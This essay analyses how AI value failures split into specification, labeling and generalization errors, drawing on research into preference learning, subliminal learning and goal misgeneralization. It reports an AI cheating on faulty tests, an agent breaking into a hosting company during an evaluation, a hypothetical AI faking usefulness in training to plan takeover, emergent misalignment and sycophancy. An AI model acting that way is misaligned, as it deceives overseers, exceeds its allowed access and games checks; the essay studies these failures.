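Changing the circumstances in which people choose can reveal more than asking them the same question again. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. If each option succeeds half the time and the person mistakes a fifth of the failures for successes, they behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed 60 percent of the time. The observer cannot tell the two apart, however long they watch.

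The observer can learn more by making one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person abandons it, while someone with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against their existing beliefs, keeps choosing it. The test can miss a constant bias. For example, a person who overlooks some successes but recognizes every failure reacts to a run of failures just as an unbiased person does. Even when the test works, it relies on a mathematical description of the bias that the researchers supplied beforehand.

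If a labeler's choice between two replies changes when the replies swap places on the screen, the company will call that a mistake, because nobody values a reply for being on the left. If the choice changes when one reply gets longer, it is less obvious whether that is a mistake, because some people do want longer replies.

### Comparisons with known answers

The company can also include comparisons to which it knows the right answer. If labelers get 25 percent of these wrong, then e is 0.25, and the equation gives a v of 0.1, so one labeler in ten values flattery. This assumes that labelers err equally often on the other comparisons. They may err more often on those, since comparisons with known answers are likely to be easy.

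Somebody also had to specify the known answers. This is easy for the school essay that misdates the Battle of Hastings, because a reply confirming the date is false. For the weak poem, the company can only enter its own opinion as the right answer, and a labeler with different taste will seem to have erred. So these comparisons measure how often labelers depart from the specification, which a company needs to know to estimate its rate of labeling errors, but they don't reveal what the labelers value.

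### Assuming how people err

Research on noisy labels often uses a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that an item with a given true label receives each possible recorded label. *Dual T* (2020) notes that noisy labels alone don't determine this matrix. Researchers usually address this by finding anchor points, items that certainly belong to a particular class. For example, if the honest reply in a pair is certainly better, but 30 percent of the labels favor the flattering reply, labelers make that error 30 percent of the time.

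Datasets rarely come with marked anchor points, so algorithms use the items with the most one-sided labels instead. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) points out that this method selects an item even when there are no anchor points, and that more data does not correct the resulting estimate. If a tenth of labelers really wanted flattery even in the most one-sided pair, the algorithm would record their preference as a 10 percent error rate.

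The method also assumes that error rates are the same for every item. If they vary, the matrix again can't be identified without a further assumption, according to *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019). Labelers' error rates presumably do vary, because flattery is more tempting in some comparisons than in others.

Preference learning usually assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they pick the better reply more often when the difference in value is larger. The probability of choosing the honest reply is then

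1 / (1 + exp(−βd)),

where d is how much more valuable the honest reply is and β is how reliably people act on the difference. Labelers chose honesty 70 percent of the time, so βd is about 0.85. As β is positive by assumption, the honest reply must be the more valuable one, which excludes the possibility that everyone values flattery. The model also treats a genuine split among labelers as a mild preference that they all share.

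Armstrong and Mindermann object that people deviate from rationality in systematic ways, so a mistake that someone makes repeatedly will look like a preference. Some methods give each annotator a separate rationality parameter, β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this still reduces each person to one number in all contexts. One number can't describe a labeler who is careful about facts but easily swayed by a warm tone.

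Data on response times can help relax the assumption that all labelers have the same preferences. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) model a labeler as accumulating evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce quick decisions. Labelers who are firmly split over flattery will therefore decide faster than labelers who are all nearly indifferent. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together recover the average preference, even if each anonymous labeler makes only one choice.

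The proof requires all labelers to have the same threshold, since otherwise a hasty labeler could look like one with strong preferences. It also treats anything that consistently pushes a labeler toward a reply as part of that reply's value, so a fixed bias toward flattery would be counted as a preference. The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on people's choices between sooner and later rewards. Standard datasets of preferences between AI replies don't yet record response times.

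### What is impossible and what is not

No number of choices is enough to show which choices are mistakes without an added assumption about what people want or how they err, though such an assumption sometimes makes this possible. For example, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) proves that enough choices between pairs of options will reveal a person's preference, provided that a single underlying preference governs the choices and some technical conditions hold. Armstrong and Mindermann call the added assumptions "normative" because they include a view of what counts as roughly rational. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share many such assumptions.

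Asking labelers what they meant still requires assumptions, because their answers are also behavior that must be interpreted. VariErr counts withdrawn labels as errors, which assumes that a labeler's second judgment reflects what they meant better than the first.

Evidence about how someone reached a choice can reveal more than their behavior does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls either way. Someone who could read the procedure in her head, and knew what its parts stood for, could tell which motive she had, but nobody can read a labeler's mind this way.

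A company with a written specification often doesn't need to tell labelers' mistakes apart from their values. The label approving the wrong date for Hastings departs from the written principle, so it is an error even if the labeler loves flattery. The impossibility result matters most when the labels are the specification, or when the written principle leaves the decision to the labeler's taste. It also applies to specification errors, because the designers' real wishes are no easier to infer from their behavior than the labelers' are.

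*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) shows how a written rule can reveal a fault that choices alone can't. The researchers had Gemma, an AI model, choose between replies under Claude's constitution, then fitted a reward model that scores replies on a list of written criteria. The fitted model rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The researchers could call this a fault without knowing what Gemma values, and they propose deciding in advance whether such criteria raise or lower the score, so that the labels can't reverse them. When they penalized sycophancy, a model's feedback on a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like it.

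## Whether generalization depends entirely on the data

According to premise 2, the examples that the supportive assistant learned from determined what it would tell the man with the ice cubes.

James Betker's *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023) states the premise in its strongest form, that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and not by its architecture, training settings or optimizer. Betker had trained many generative models in almost a year at OpenAI, and he reports that nearly every model with enough weights and training time ends up at the same point if the dataset is the same. Large image generators with quite different network designs produced the same images, and so did two different procedures for generating an image. The models even picked up incidental patterns, such as which photos people tend to take.

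The post is short and contains no measurements, but the observation is plausible. It concerns models producing the kind of thing their dataset contains. A huge collection of photos leaves little doubt about what a typical photo looks like, so it isn't surprising that different networks trained on it produce similar results. Betker doesn't discuss how two such models behave on inputs their dataset barely covers, which is where the assistant went wrong.

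### Why examples don't determine a rule

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. As with addition and "quus", the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two imply different colors for emeralds first examined after the date.

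Goodman argued that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is contrived. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity similarly depends on the programming language.

The same thing can happen with a company's labels. Suppose the assistant can only encourage or warn a user, and there are only four kinds of request. Labelers have correctly marked encouragement as the better response to good poems and to flawed ones, which leaves four rules that fit their labels.

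| Request | In training? | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good poem | Yes | Encourage | Encourage | Encourage | Encourage |
| Flawed poem | Yes | Encourage | Encourage | Encourage | Encourage |
| Sound business plan | No | Encourage | Encourage | Warn | Warn |
| Ice cubes by post | No | Encourage | Warn | Encourage | Warn |

Rule A is to encourage everyone. Rule B, which the company wants, is to warn people who are about to lose money on a plan that can't work. But an assistant that follows rule A makes no mistakes in training, and neither does one that follows rule C, which is to warn people only about good plans.

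The table also illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. A learner that settles on rule A handles both new requests correctly if A is right, one if B or C is right, and neither if D is right. On average it gets one of the two right, the same as guessing. A learner that settled on B, C or D would have the same average, because for any new request, half of the rules that fit the training examples give "encourage" and half give "warn". Wolpert proved more generally that all learning methods do equally well on cases outside their training sets when their results are averaged over all possible rules with equal weight.

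Learning works in practice because some rules are more likely to be right than others, and rules like C are rarely right. But a learner can benefit from this only if it already favors some rules over others. This preference, called its inductive bias, can come from the network's architecture, its starting weights, the optimizer or earlier training. The labels about poems can't supply it, since all four rules fit them perfectly.

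More labels would help. One correct label on the ice-cube plan would eliminate rules A and C, and one on a sound business plan would then eliminate D. Since there are only four kinds of request here, the company could label them all, and premise 2 would then be true of any learner that fits its examples. But a real assistant receives far more kinds of request than anyone can label.

### Same data, different results

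Researchers can test premise 2 by keeping the data fixed and changing something else. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained network and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the random order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer.

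On new examples of the same kind, the copies were as alike as Betker would expect. Their accuracy ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies for a shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swapped sentences like these, one copy got everything wrong and another got 66.2 percent right.

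The copies were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of test sentences, so chance didn't affect everything they did. Where it did, it seems to have led them to different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study of the same 100 copies, which found that if you picture the training error as a landscape, the copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lie in separate valleys.

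*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same sensitivity to arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. The paper attributes this to underspecification, which means that several different rules fit the training data equally well. According to the paper, underspecification makes copies of a model differ from one another under new conditions, whereas conditions that are simply harder make all the copies worse together.

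These experiments used models that are now old and tested skills rather than goals. Later research on subliminal learning concerns preferences, which are closer to what this literature means by values. Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about the animal, but after training it often named that animal as its favorite.

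This happened when the student and the teacher came from the same original model, but Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between unrelated models. Their mathematical explanation is that if two networks start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other on any subject also makes it more like the other in general. On this account, a student would pick up a love of owls from the numbers only if it started out like the teacher.

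*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer even between models that differed in starting weights, in the order of their pre-training data, in the texts themselves, in size and in architecture, though it was usually much weaker. In the Pythia family of small language models, 97 percent of students that shared the teacher's original model had a stronger preference for the teacher's favored animal than any control student. The median student among them was 35.3 percentage points more likely to name the animal than its matched control. When teacher and student differed in both starting weights and data order, only 19 percent of students beat every control, and their median gain was 0.8 points. However, sharing a model was not consistently an advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead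 of from finished lists of numbers.

The training method can change what a student model learns from the same data. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained the same student model in different ways on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. When they adjusted all of the student's weights, it named cats as its favorite animal 3 percent of the time. When they instead trained a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the original weights that can change the model in only a few directions, the student with the smallest adapter named cats 87 percent of the time. Both figures are for the learning rate that produced the strongest preference with that method.

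Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on such adapters. They found it was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues attribute the peak at medium sizes to using one learning rate for every adapter size. With 500,000 sequences, they found that adapter size hardly mattered, and they also got strong transfer when they trained all the weights.

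That last result supports Betker, because different training methods produced similar students once there was enough data. But the data had to be new. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, students with large adapters acquired a weaker preference from 40 passes through 10,000 sequences than from two passes through the 25,800. Developers always have a limited number of distinct examples, and the choice of method can matter a great deal before the models converge.

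A defender of premise 2 could reply that the love of cats must have been in the numbers somewhere. This is partly right, because how often the teacher used each number carries information about its preference. Tang and colleagues generated artificial sequences that matched only these frequencies, drawing each number independently. The sequences produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

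Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from 13 different points in a model's pre-training. They could predict the transfer accurately by multiplying a number for the teacher by a number for the student and correcting for how close the two points were. In Pythia, this formula accounted for 95 to 98 percent of the variation. If transfer is a product of two factors, it makes little sense to ask whether it comes from the teacher's data or from the student. Researchers can still measure each factor separately by pairing each teacher with many students.

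### What matters in the data besides correct labels

Changing the data can change a model's values dramatically, sometimes without changing whether the labels are correct.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. The trained model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. In a control experiment, they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Training on these examples didn't make the model broadly misaligned.

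A labeler who checked only whether the code was secure would give both sets of answers the same labels, even though secretly adding a flaw to someone's program betrays them and supplying one for a class does what the user asked. The request is part of the data, and it affects what the model learns from the answer.

Training choices affect this kind of generalization too. Feng and colleagues describe others' research that kept the misalignment narrow by penalizing the model for departing from its original behavior. But in their own experiments on hidden preferences, similar penalties made the preference spread more strongly. A developer therefore can't assume that keeping a model close to its original behavior will limit what it learns.

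Another experiment from 2025 increased cheating by training a model only on honest solutions. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by treating the faulty test as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the faulty one, and it cheated in 28 percent of its solutions. They then sampled ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones, had another AI model look for remaining cheats, and checked the results by hand, which left 146 examples.

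Training GPT-4o-mini on these honest solutions without the instruction to pass the tests at any cost made it cheat significantly more on new problems of the same kind. When the instruction was left in, the training made it cheat less.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Training without the instruction increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. In every model, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it. The effect of the same examples therefore depended on how the model already behaved.

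Critics objected that the examples weren't really clean. Each contained the model's written reasoning and its program, and the model had produced that reasoning under an instruction to pass the tests at any cost. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20 percent. In some, it considered a workaround for the faulty test before writing an honest program. Training on such text could easily teach a model to think about cheating.

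The researchers largely accept this, and their own explanation is similar. They say they had selected for the right outcomes without selecting for the right reasons. They were surprised that the reasoning could outweigh final answers that were honest in every example. They argue that the effect isn't purely subliminal, because it also appeared in other models, although subliminal learning may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini. They agree that training a model on the programs alone, which they hadn't done, would be a valuable test of how much of the effect came from the reasoning.

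Another worry was that the AI judge had missed some cheats. The researchers had found and removed two or three of these. They had also seen the effect earlier in a multiple-choice version of the task, which didn't need a judge.

The experiment shows that correct labels on final answers don't guarantee good generalization. But nobody had labeled the reasoning, and a company that wanted honest reasoning would have rejected some of it, so the experiment doesn't show that cheating can come from examples with nothing wrong in them. The experiment was also small and covered only one kind of task, and the researchers think the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

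The choice of training situations can matter even when every reward is correct and there is no suspicious text. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner usually earned the same reward as going to the cheese. The researchers varied α, the share of training mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

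Suppose the best possible score in a maze is 1, the worst is 0, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there and at most 1 when it isn't, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops at an imperfect policy whose average score is within some small distance ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, the mouse that ignores the cheese scores well enough for training to produce it. Whether training does produce it depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the researchers deliberately leave out of the proof.

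In their experiments, mice given ordinary training went to the corner unless at least about 10 percent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1 percent was enough to teach the mouse to follow the cheese instead of the dish. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 percent was enough in CoinRun, so the proportion needed varies from game to game.

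Abdel Sadek and colleagues then had the training algorithm favor mazes where the mouse had high regret, meaning it scored far below the best possible score. A mouse that goes to the corner has high regret only when the cheese is somewhere else, so the algorithm gave it more of those mazes. If training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the mouse provably loses no more than ε on average under any mix of the available mazes. In practice, when α was 1 percent, all the regret-based methods taught the mouse to find the cheese, where ordinary training with the same reward had failed.

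These methods still failed when informative mazes were too rare for the algorithm to find. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is right in the unusual mazes, which is harder to ensure when labelers supply the reward.

This is good evidence that data affect which goal a system learns. But the algorithm chose the mazes in response to what the mouse did, so the training method partly determined the data. This is normal in reinforcement learning, because even with a fixed set of mazes, the mouse's movements determine what it experiences.

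### Whether pre-training data explain the inductive bias

A defender of premise 2 can best reply that inductive bias also comes from data. Before any labeler rated its replies, the supportive assistant had learned from an enormous amount of text about poems, business plans and mortgages. If it treats a mortgage like a poem, that text may be the reason. Premise 2 would then be about all the data a model has learned from.

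Goodman solved his own puzzle in a similar way. He held that we are right to expect green emeralds because people have used "green" in many past predictions, while nobody has used "grue". Evidence also suggests that pre-training changes how a model learns from later examples. Tang and colleagues found that number sequences transferred preferences only weakly between models from early in pre-training, and that the effect rose sharply later in pre-training.

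But the timing and size of that rise varied between models of the same size trained on the same texts. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated BERT's pre-training with different random seeds. After further training, the models' accuracy on sentences designed to expose shortcuts varied by nearly 20 percent, depending on the pre-training seed. The same pre-training data can therefore produce models with different inductive biases.

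Pre-training also can't explain the difference between the students that named cats 3 percent and 87 percent of the time, since they had the same pre-training and the same number sequences. Pre-training is itself learning from a finite set of examples, and many rules fit those examples. Without any inductive bias at the start, nothing would make a network learn one of these rules rather than another, so some of the bias has to come from the architecture, the starting weights and the optimizer.

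A defender could also count all of these as data. That would make premise 2 true by definition, just as calling every reward a label makes premise 1 true by definition. In the ordinary sense of "data", premise 2 is false. But the data do strongly influence how a given learner generalizes, and the relevant data include the prompts, the reasoning and the choice of situations as well as the labels.

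If the company trained its assistant twice on the same data with different random seeds, one version might warn the man that his ice will melt and the other might wish him luck. The labels couldn't explain the difference, because they were the same for both versions. But both might have warned him if the data had included some frank replies about risky plans, so the company could still reasonably call the data inadequate.

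## Whether every value failure is all three errors at once

Both premises have exceptions, but the conclusion could still be true. Value failures are hard to sort, even for specialists. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, once asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether an imaginary failure was outer misalignment, where the training objective is wrong, or inner misalignment, where the system learns something other than its objective.

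In the short version of the story, a company trains an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers check each one, and if it is useful, they merge it and the system gets a reward. They never misjudge a pull request during training. After release, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. In the long version, the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into trusting it, while already planning to take over the world.

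Most of the researchers called the short version outer misalignment, and almost all called the long version inner misalignment. But the long version only adds information to the short one. If that information makes the failure clearly inner, someone who has heard only the short version should answer "inner" or "I can't tell".

Shah suspects that people blame whatever the story describes. The short version describes only the training process, while the long version also describes what the system was thinking. The three engineers who investigated the ice-cube conversation may have done something similar. But the quiz was small and informal, and the researchers quickly changed their minds when they discussed it.

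One reader replied that both versions involve both kinds of failure. The reader argued that rewarding merged pull requests didn't convey enough about what the programmers wanted, and that the system developed unwanted behavior the reward didn't rule out. This is close to step 3 of the argument, but it leaves out labeling errors. The programmers judged every pull request correctly, so the story contains all three errors only if correct labeling requires more than that.

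### Three ways to sort a failure

Shah considered three ways of making the sorting precise and didn't like any of them.

Sorting by objective uses the same three levels as Rudner and Toner's scheme. Misalignment is outer if the designers built something into training that they didn't want, and inner if the system's behavior departs from what they built in. But it can be unclear what they built in. The rewards for pull requests could express the objective of implementing a feature well, in a programmer's judgment. The farms of useless print statements do badly on that objective, so they are inner misalignment. Or the rewards could express the objective of getting programmers to merge pull requests. The farms do very well on that one, so they are outer misalignment. The two objectives give the same rewards throughout training, just as addition and "quus" give the same answers to small sums.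 To choose between them, we would have to know what reward the programmers "would have" given in a situation that never arose.

Richard Ngo's test in *Outer vs inner misalignment* has the same difficulty. It checks how the unwanted behavior scores on the original reward function, but Ngo acknowledges that there may be many reasonable ways to extend that function to conditions very different from those in training.

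Another reader objected that we can often find out what the reward would have been, by asking the labelers or running the reward model, but that the answer is irrelevant because a reward nobody gave had no effect on the system. It had no effect, but it can still serve as a standard, just as a teacher can use an answer key to mark an exam even if the student never saw the key.

Sorting by generalization means classifying a failure using only the feedback the system actually received. The misalignment is outer if some of that feedback was bad and inner if all of it was good. This leaves "good feedback" undefined. If it means rewarding good pull requests and not bad ones, both versions of the story are inner misalignment. If it also means rewarding good pull requests only when the system wrote them for good reasons, the long version is outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded deceit.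 The short version is then ambiguous, since it omits the system's reasons.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the distinction in reply to Shah. In the tenth part of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he calls a system outer-aligned if it gets high rewards when it satisfies the designer's intentions and low rewards when it doesn't. It is inner-aligned if the value it places on a plan reflects the rewards the plan would bring. Byrnes counts both versions of the story as inner misalignment, because nobody can identify a moment in training when the programmers rewarded behavior they didn't intend.

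He limits this defense to training that rewards only outward behavior, which he thinks is almost certainly a terrible plan. He says the terms stop being meaningful once rewards also depend on the system's thoughts. Shah thinks the terms could still have a meaning but wouldn't be very useful, because most failures are complicated mixtures and it isn't clear how much bad feedback makes a failure outer. That is a problem only if every failure has to go into one category, but a failure can involve two errors.

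Ngo classifies mixed failures by root cause, asking whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases were primarily responsible. Since both contribute to everything a system does, he suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few examples would have been enough, and clearly inner if the inductive bias was so strong that changing the rewards would hardly have helped. Shah replies that there is often no single root cause.

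Ngo also notes that his classification will shift as techniques improve. If developers learn to base rewards on a network's internal activations, they will be able to prevent some failures that no reward can prevent today, and those failures will then count as outer. He welcomes this because outer failures are easier to see and fix. His classification is also flexible for systems that keep learning after release. He blames the rewards if better ones could have corrected the system in time, but sees no need to decide whether "in time" means within 10 training steps or 100,000.

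All this makes sense as a way to measure how easily developers could have prevented a failure by changing rewards, but it would be an odd way to find out who made a mistake, because a later invention can't make a correct reward incorrect.

### Counting generalization failures as specification errors

Sorting value failures into three kinds of error would be unnecessary if one kind included the others. In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), John Wentworth argued that if training finds the best-scoring system and that system fails in a new environment, the objective is always at fault.

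His proof has two cases. Suppose that training produces a system with unwanted behavior. If no system could have scored higher in training, then the objective gave the highest possible score to a system with unwanted behavior. If some system could have scored higher, then the training algorithm failed to find the highest-scoring system.

Wentworth illustrates the cases with evolution, treating reproductive fitness in the ancestral environment as the objective. Wanting birth control pills didn't reduce our ancestors' fitness, because there were no pills, so he calls birth control a failure of the objective. Masturbation was already possible and presumably wasted some effort, so he attributes it to imperfect optimization. By the same reasoning, the CoinRun failure was also a failure of the objective, because an agent that always went right could do as well in the training levels as one that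 pursued the coin.

Critics objected that training never covers everything that can happen, so nearly every failure would be outer under this definition. Wentworth replied that training has to produce systems that cope with the changes that matter, but doesn't have to match the world.

The proof also assumes that a good objective makes every top-scoring system behave well. One critic thought this practically impossible and suggested requiring only that some top-scoring system behave well. CoinRun's reward meets that requirement, since an agent that seeks the coin also gets the top score. The reward is also correct if we average it over all possible levels instead of just the training levels, because an agent that ignores the coin then scores badly. So whether CoinRun's objective was wrong depends on whether "the objective" means the reward function alone or together with the training levels.

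After this discussion, Wentworth concluded that he and his critics had been using the terms differently. He restated his result to say that a system is guaranteed to be aligned if there is a good objective, no generalization error and full optimization. In this version, the absence of generalization error is a separate condition.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for making advanced AI safe. It names two sources of misalignment, goal misgeneralization and "specification gaming", which results from a flawed specification. But it explains misgeneralization in terms of underspecification and concludes that misalignment comes from a specification that is either incorrect or underspecified, which makes both sources sound like specification errors.

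However, any limited set of examples fits several rules. The CoinRun agent that saw some displaced coins in training could still have learned to seek coins only in levels that looked like the ones it knew. If underspecification were itself an error, every trained system would have it, including the ones that work, so it couldn't explain why one system failed and another didn't.

Developers can still be at fault for leaving too much open, but judging this requires deciding what the examples should settle and what the learner should get right without them. Suppose a company trains a system to answer questions and rewards correct answers. The system could score well by kidnapping people and making them ask easy questions. It seems unreasonable to expect the reward to cover kidnapping if the system's job is only to answer questions, but the omission looks like a serious specification error if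 the system is supposed to act freely in the world. People may agree about everything that happened in such a case and disagree only about who was responsible for ruling out kidnapping.

### Counting specification errors as generalization failures

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a reduction in the opposite direction. They start from the difficulty of expressing everything we want in one objective. For example, a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers might improve its average score by predicting routine driving more accurately while responding worse to rare hazards. They suggest writing many specific requirements, training the system on some of them, and testing whether it also meets the others. Whether the system meets a requirement left out of training then depends on whether it generalizes to that requirement.

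Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ). The loss function ℓ measures how badly the system does in a situation, D is the distribution of situations to which the requirement applies, and τ is the highest acceptable average loss. For the supportive assistant, ℓ could be 1 when a reply praises a hopeless plan and 0 otherwise, D could cover conversations with people about to risk their savings, and τ could be 0.05.

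If r is the system's average loss on a requirement, it violates the requirement when r is greater than τ. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the risk R over a collection of requirements as the average of

max(r − τ, 0)².

The system gains nothing by doing better than a threshold, so good imitation of routine driving can't make up for hitting pedestrians. They then define the misalignment gap as

G = R(all requirements) − R(training requirements).

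Suppose the assistant meets every requirement it was trained on, so its training risk is 0. A tenth of all requirements are like the one about savings, and the assistant fails these 55 percent of the time but meets the rest. Each violation adds (0.55 − 0.05)² = 0.25, so the gap is a tenth of that, or 0.025. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a system is aligned, because a system that does equally badly on all requirements has no gap.

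Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing is needed to find such violations. By one of their formulas, a company could draw 120 requirements at random and test the assistant on 35 new cases of each. An assistant that exceeded the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 5 percent of all requirements would then have at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test.

But these guarantees apply only to the collection from which the company draws its requirements. If the collection has a thousand requirements about essays and none about money, the assistant could pass every test and still praise the ice-cube plan. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing requirements that capture what people want remains an open problem. They suggest that an AI system could help write them, though that system might have the same blind spots as the one in training. They also leave open how many requirements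 a system must learn from before it can satisfy new ones.

Specification errors are therefore still possible, because the collection of requirements can differ from what the designers want. Labeling errors are possible too, since someone has to judge whether a reply praised a hopeless plan. The framework changes the boundary between specification and generalization errors. The ice-cube failure is a generalization error if the collection includes requirements about money but the training sample happens to miss them, and a specification error if nobody thought of including money at all.

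### The same fault at two stages

The name for an error also depends on which stage of training one examines. Suppose labelers correctly judge thousands of pairs of replies, and the better reply usually happens to be the longer one. The reward model learns to score replies by length, and the language model trained on those scores learns to ramble.

| Stage examined | What should be learned | Training material | Type of error |
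|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | To score replies by how well they follow the principle | Correctly labeled pairs | Generalization |
| Language model | To produce replies that the reward model scores highly | Replies and their scores | Specification |
| Both together | To follow the principle | Correctly labeled pairs | Generalization |

The reward model generalized badly from correct labels. The language model did what its objective rewarded, but the objective wasn't what the company wanted. So a generalization error in the reward model is a specification error for the language model trained on it.

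The same is true one stage earlier, because labelers also learn from instructions and examples. The labeler who approved the wrong date for the Battle of Hastings generalized badly from his instructions, which caused a labeling error in the reward model's training data.

Real systems have similar chains. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were apparently missing files they needed for the task, and the automatic checker couldn't distinguish an honest answer from a stolen one. The break-in violates OpenAI's published specification for its models on any reasonable reading, so by that standard a checker that approves a stolen answer gives it the wrong label. But if a system is trained to satisfy the checker, the checker's approval is its objective, and the same mistake is also an error in the objective.

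Shah and colleagues give an example of a single fault that can be described in two ways, even within one model. In it, an assistant's comments on an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion of it 80 percent of the time. One possible reason they list is incorrect training inputs, since raters may have rewarded replies that matched their own views. Another is flawed cognition, since part of the model infers what the user feels and this affects its evaluation. They warn that these two categories may not be clearly separable. In this example, both could apply. If raters rewarded agreement, the model needed some way to detect opinions, so the incorrect inputs could have produced the flawed cognition.

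These cases support the idea that people can describe one fault in several ways. But they don't show that it is all three errors at once, because the fault in the reward model is one definite kind of error at each stage. Similarly, a loan is an asset for the bank and a debt for the borrower, but assets and debts are still different things. Two engineers who disagree about whether the rambling assistant has a specification error or a generalization error may only need to say which model they mean.

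### Causes that are not errors

Even if both premises were true, step 3 wouldn't follow from them. If labels interpret the specification and generalization depends on the data, then changing the training examples, their labels or the principle behind the labels could have changed the assistant's answer. All three are therefore causes of the failure, even if only one of them was mistaken.

Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The collision wouldn't have happened if the cyclist had left home five minutes later, so the time she left was one of its causes. But leaving then wasn't an error, because she had no reason to leave later. Anything that made a difference to the outcome is a cause, but we can call it an error only if it failed to meet some standard.

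An error at one stage can also affect later stages without creating new errors there. If a surveyor measures a plot as two meters too long, the architect's plan and the builder's wall will both be wrong for the plot, even though the architect used the measurements correctly and the builder followed the plan. Similarly, labelers who faithfully apply a bad principle will produce labels the company doesn't want, but if the model generalizes correctly from them, the only error is in the specification.

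Suppose the company's records show that labelers judged every poem and essay correctly and never saw a business plan. At least four changes might have prevented the failure in the ice-cube conversation.

| Change | Was the original an error? |
|---|---|
| Add a rule about warning people who are risking their savings | No, if "honest" already ruled out calling a hopeless plan bold |
| Label harsh replies to poems as better than warm ones | No, because the warm replies were better |
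| Add correctly labeled replies about risky plans | Yes, if the examples were supposed to cover financial decisions |
| Train again with a different random seed | No, because there is no correct seed |

The harsher labels on poems are the clearest case. They might have made the assistant frank enough to warn the man, but they would have been wrong, since the warm replies to the poems were right. The company could therefore have prevented the failure by introducing labeling errors, but that doesn't mean the original labels were mistaken.

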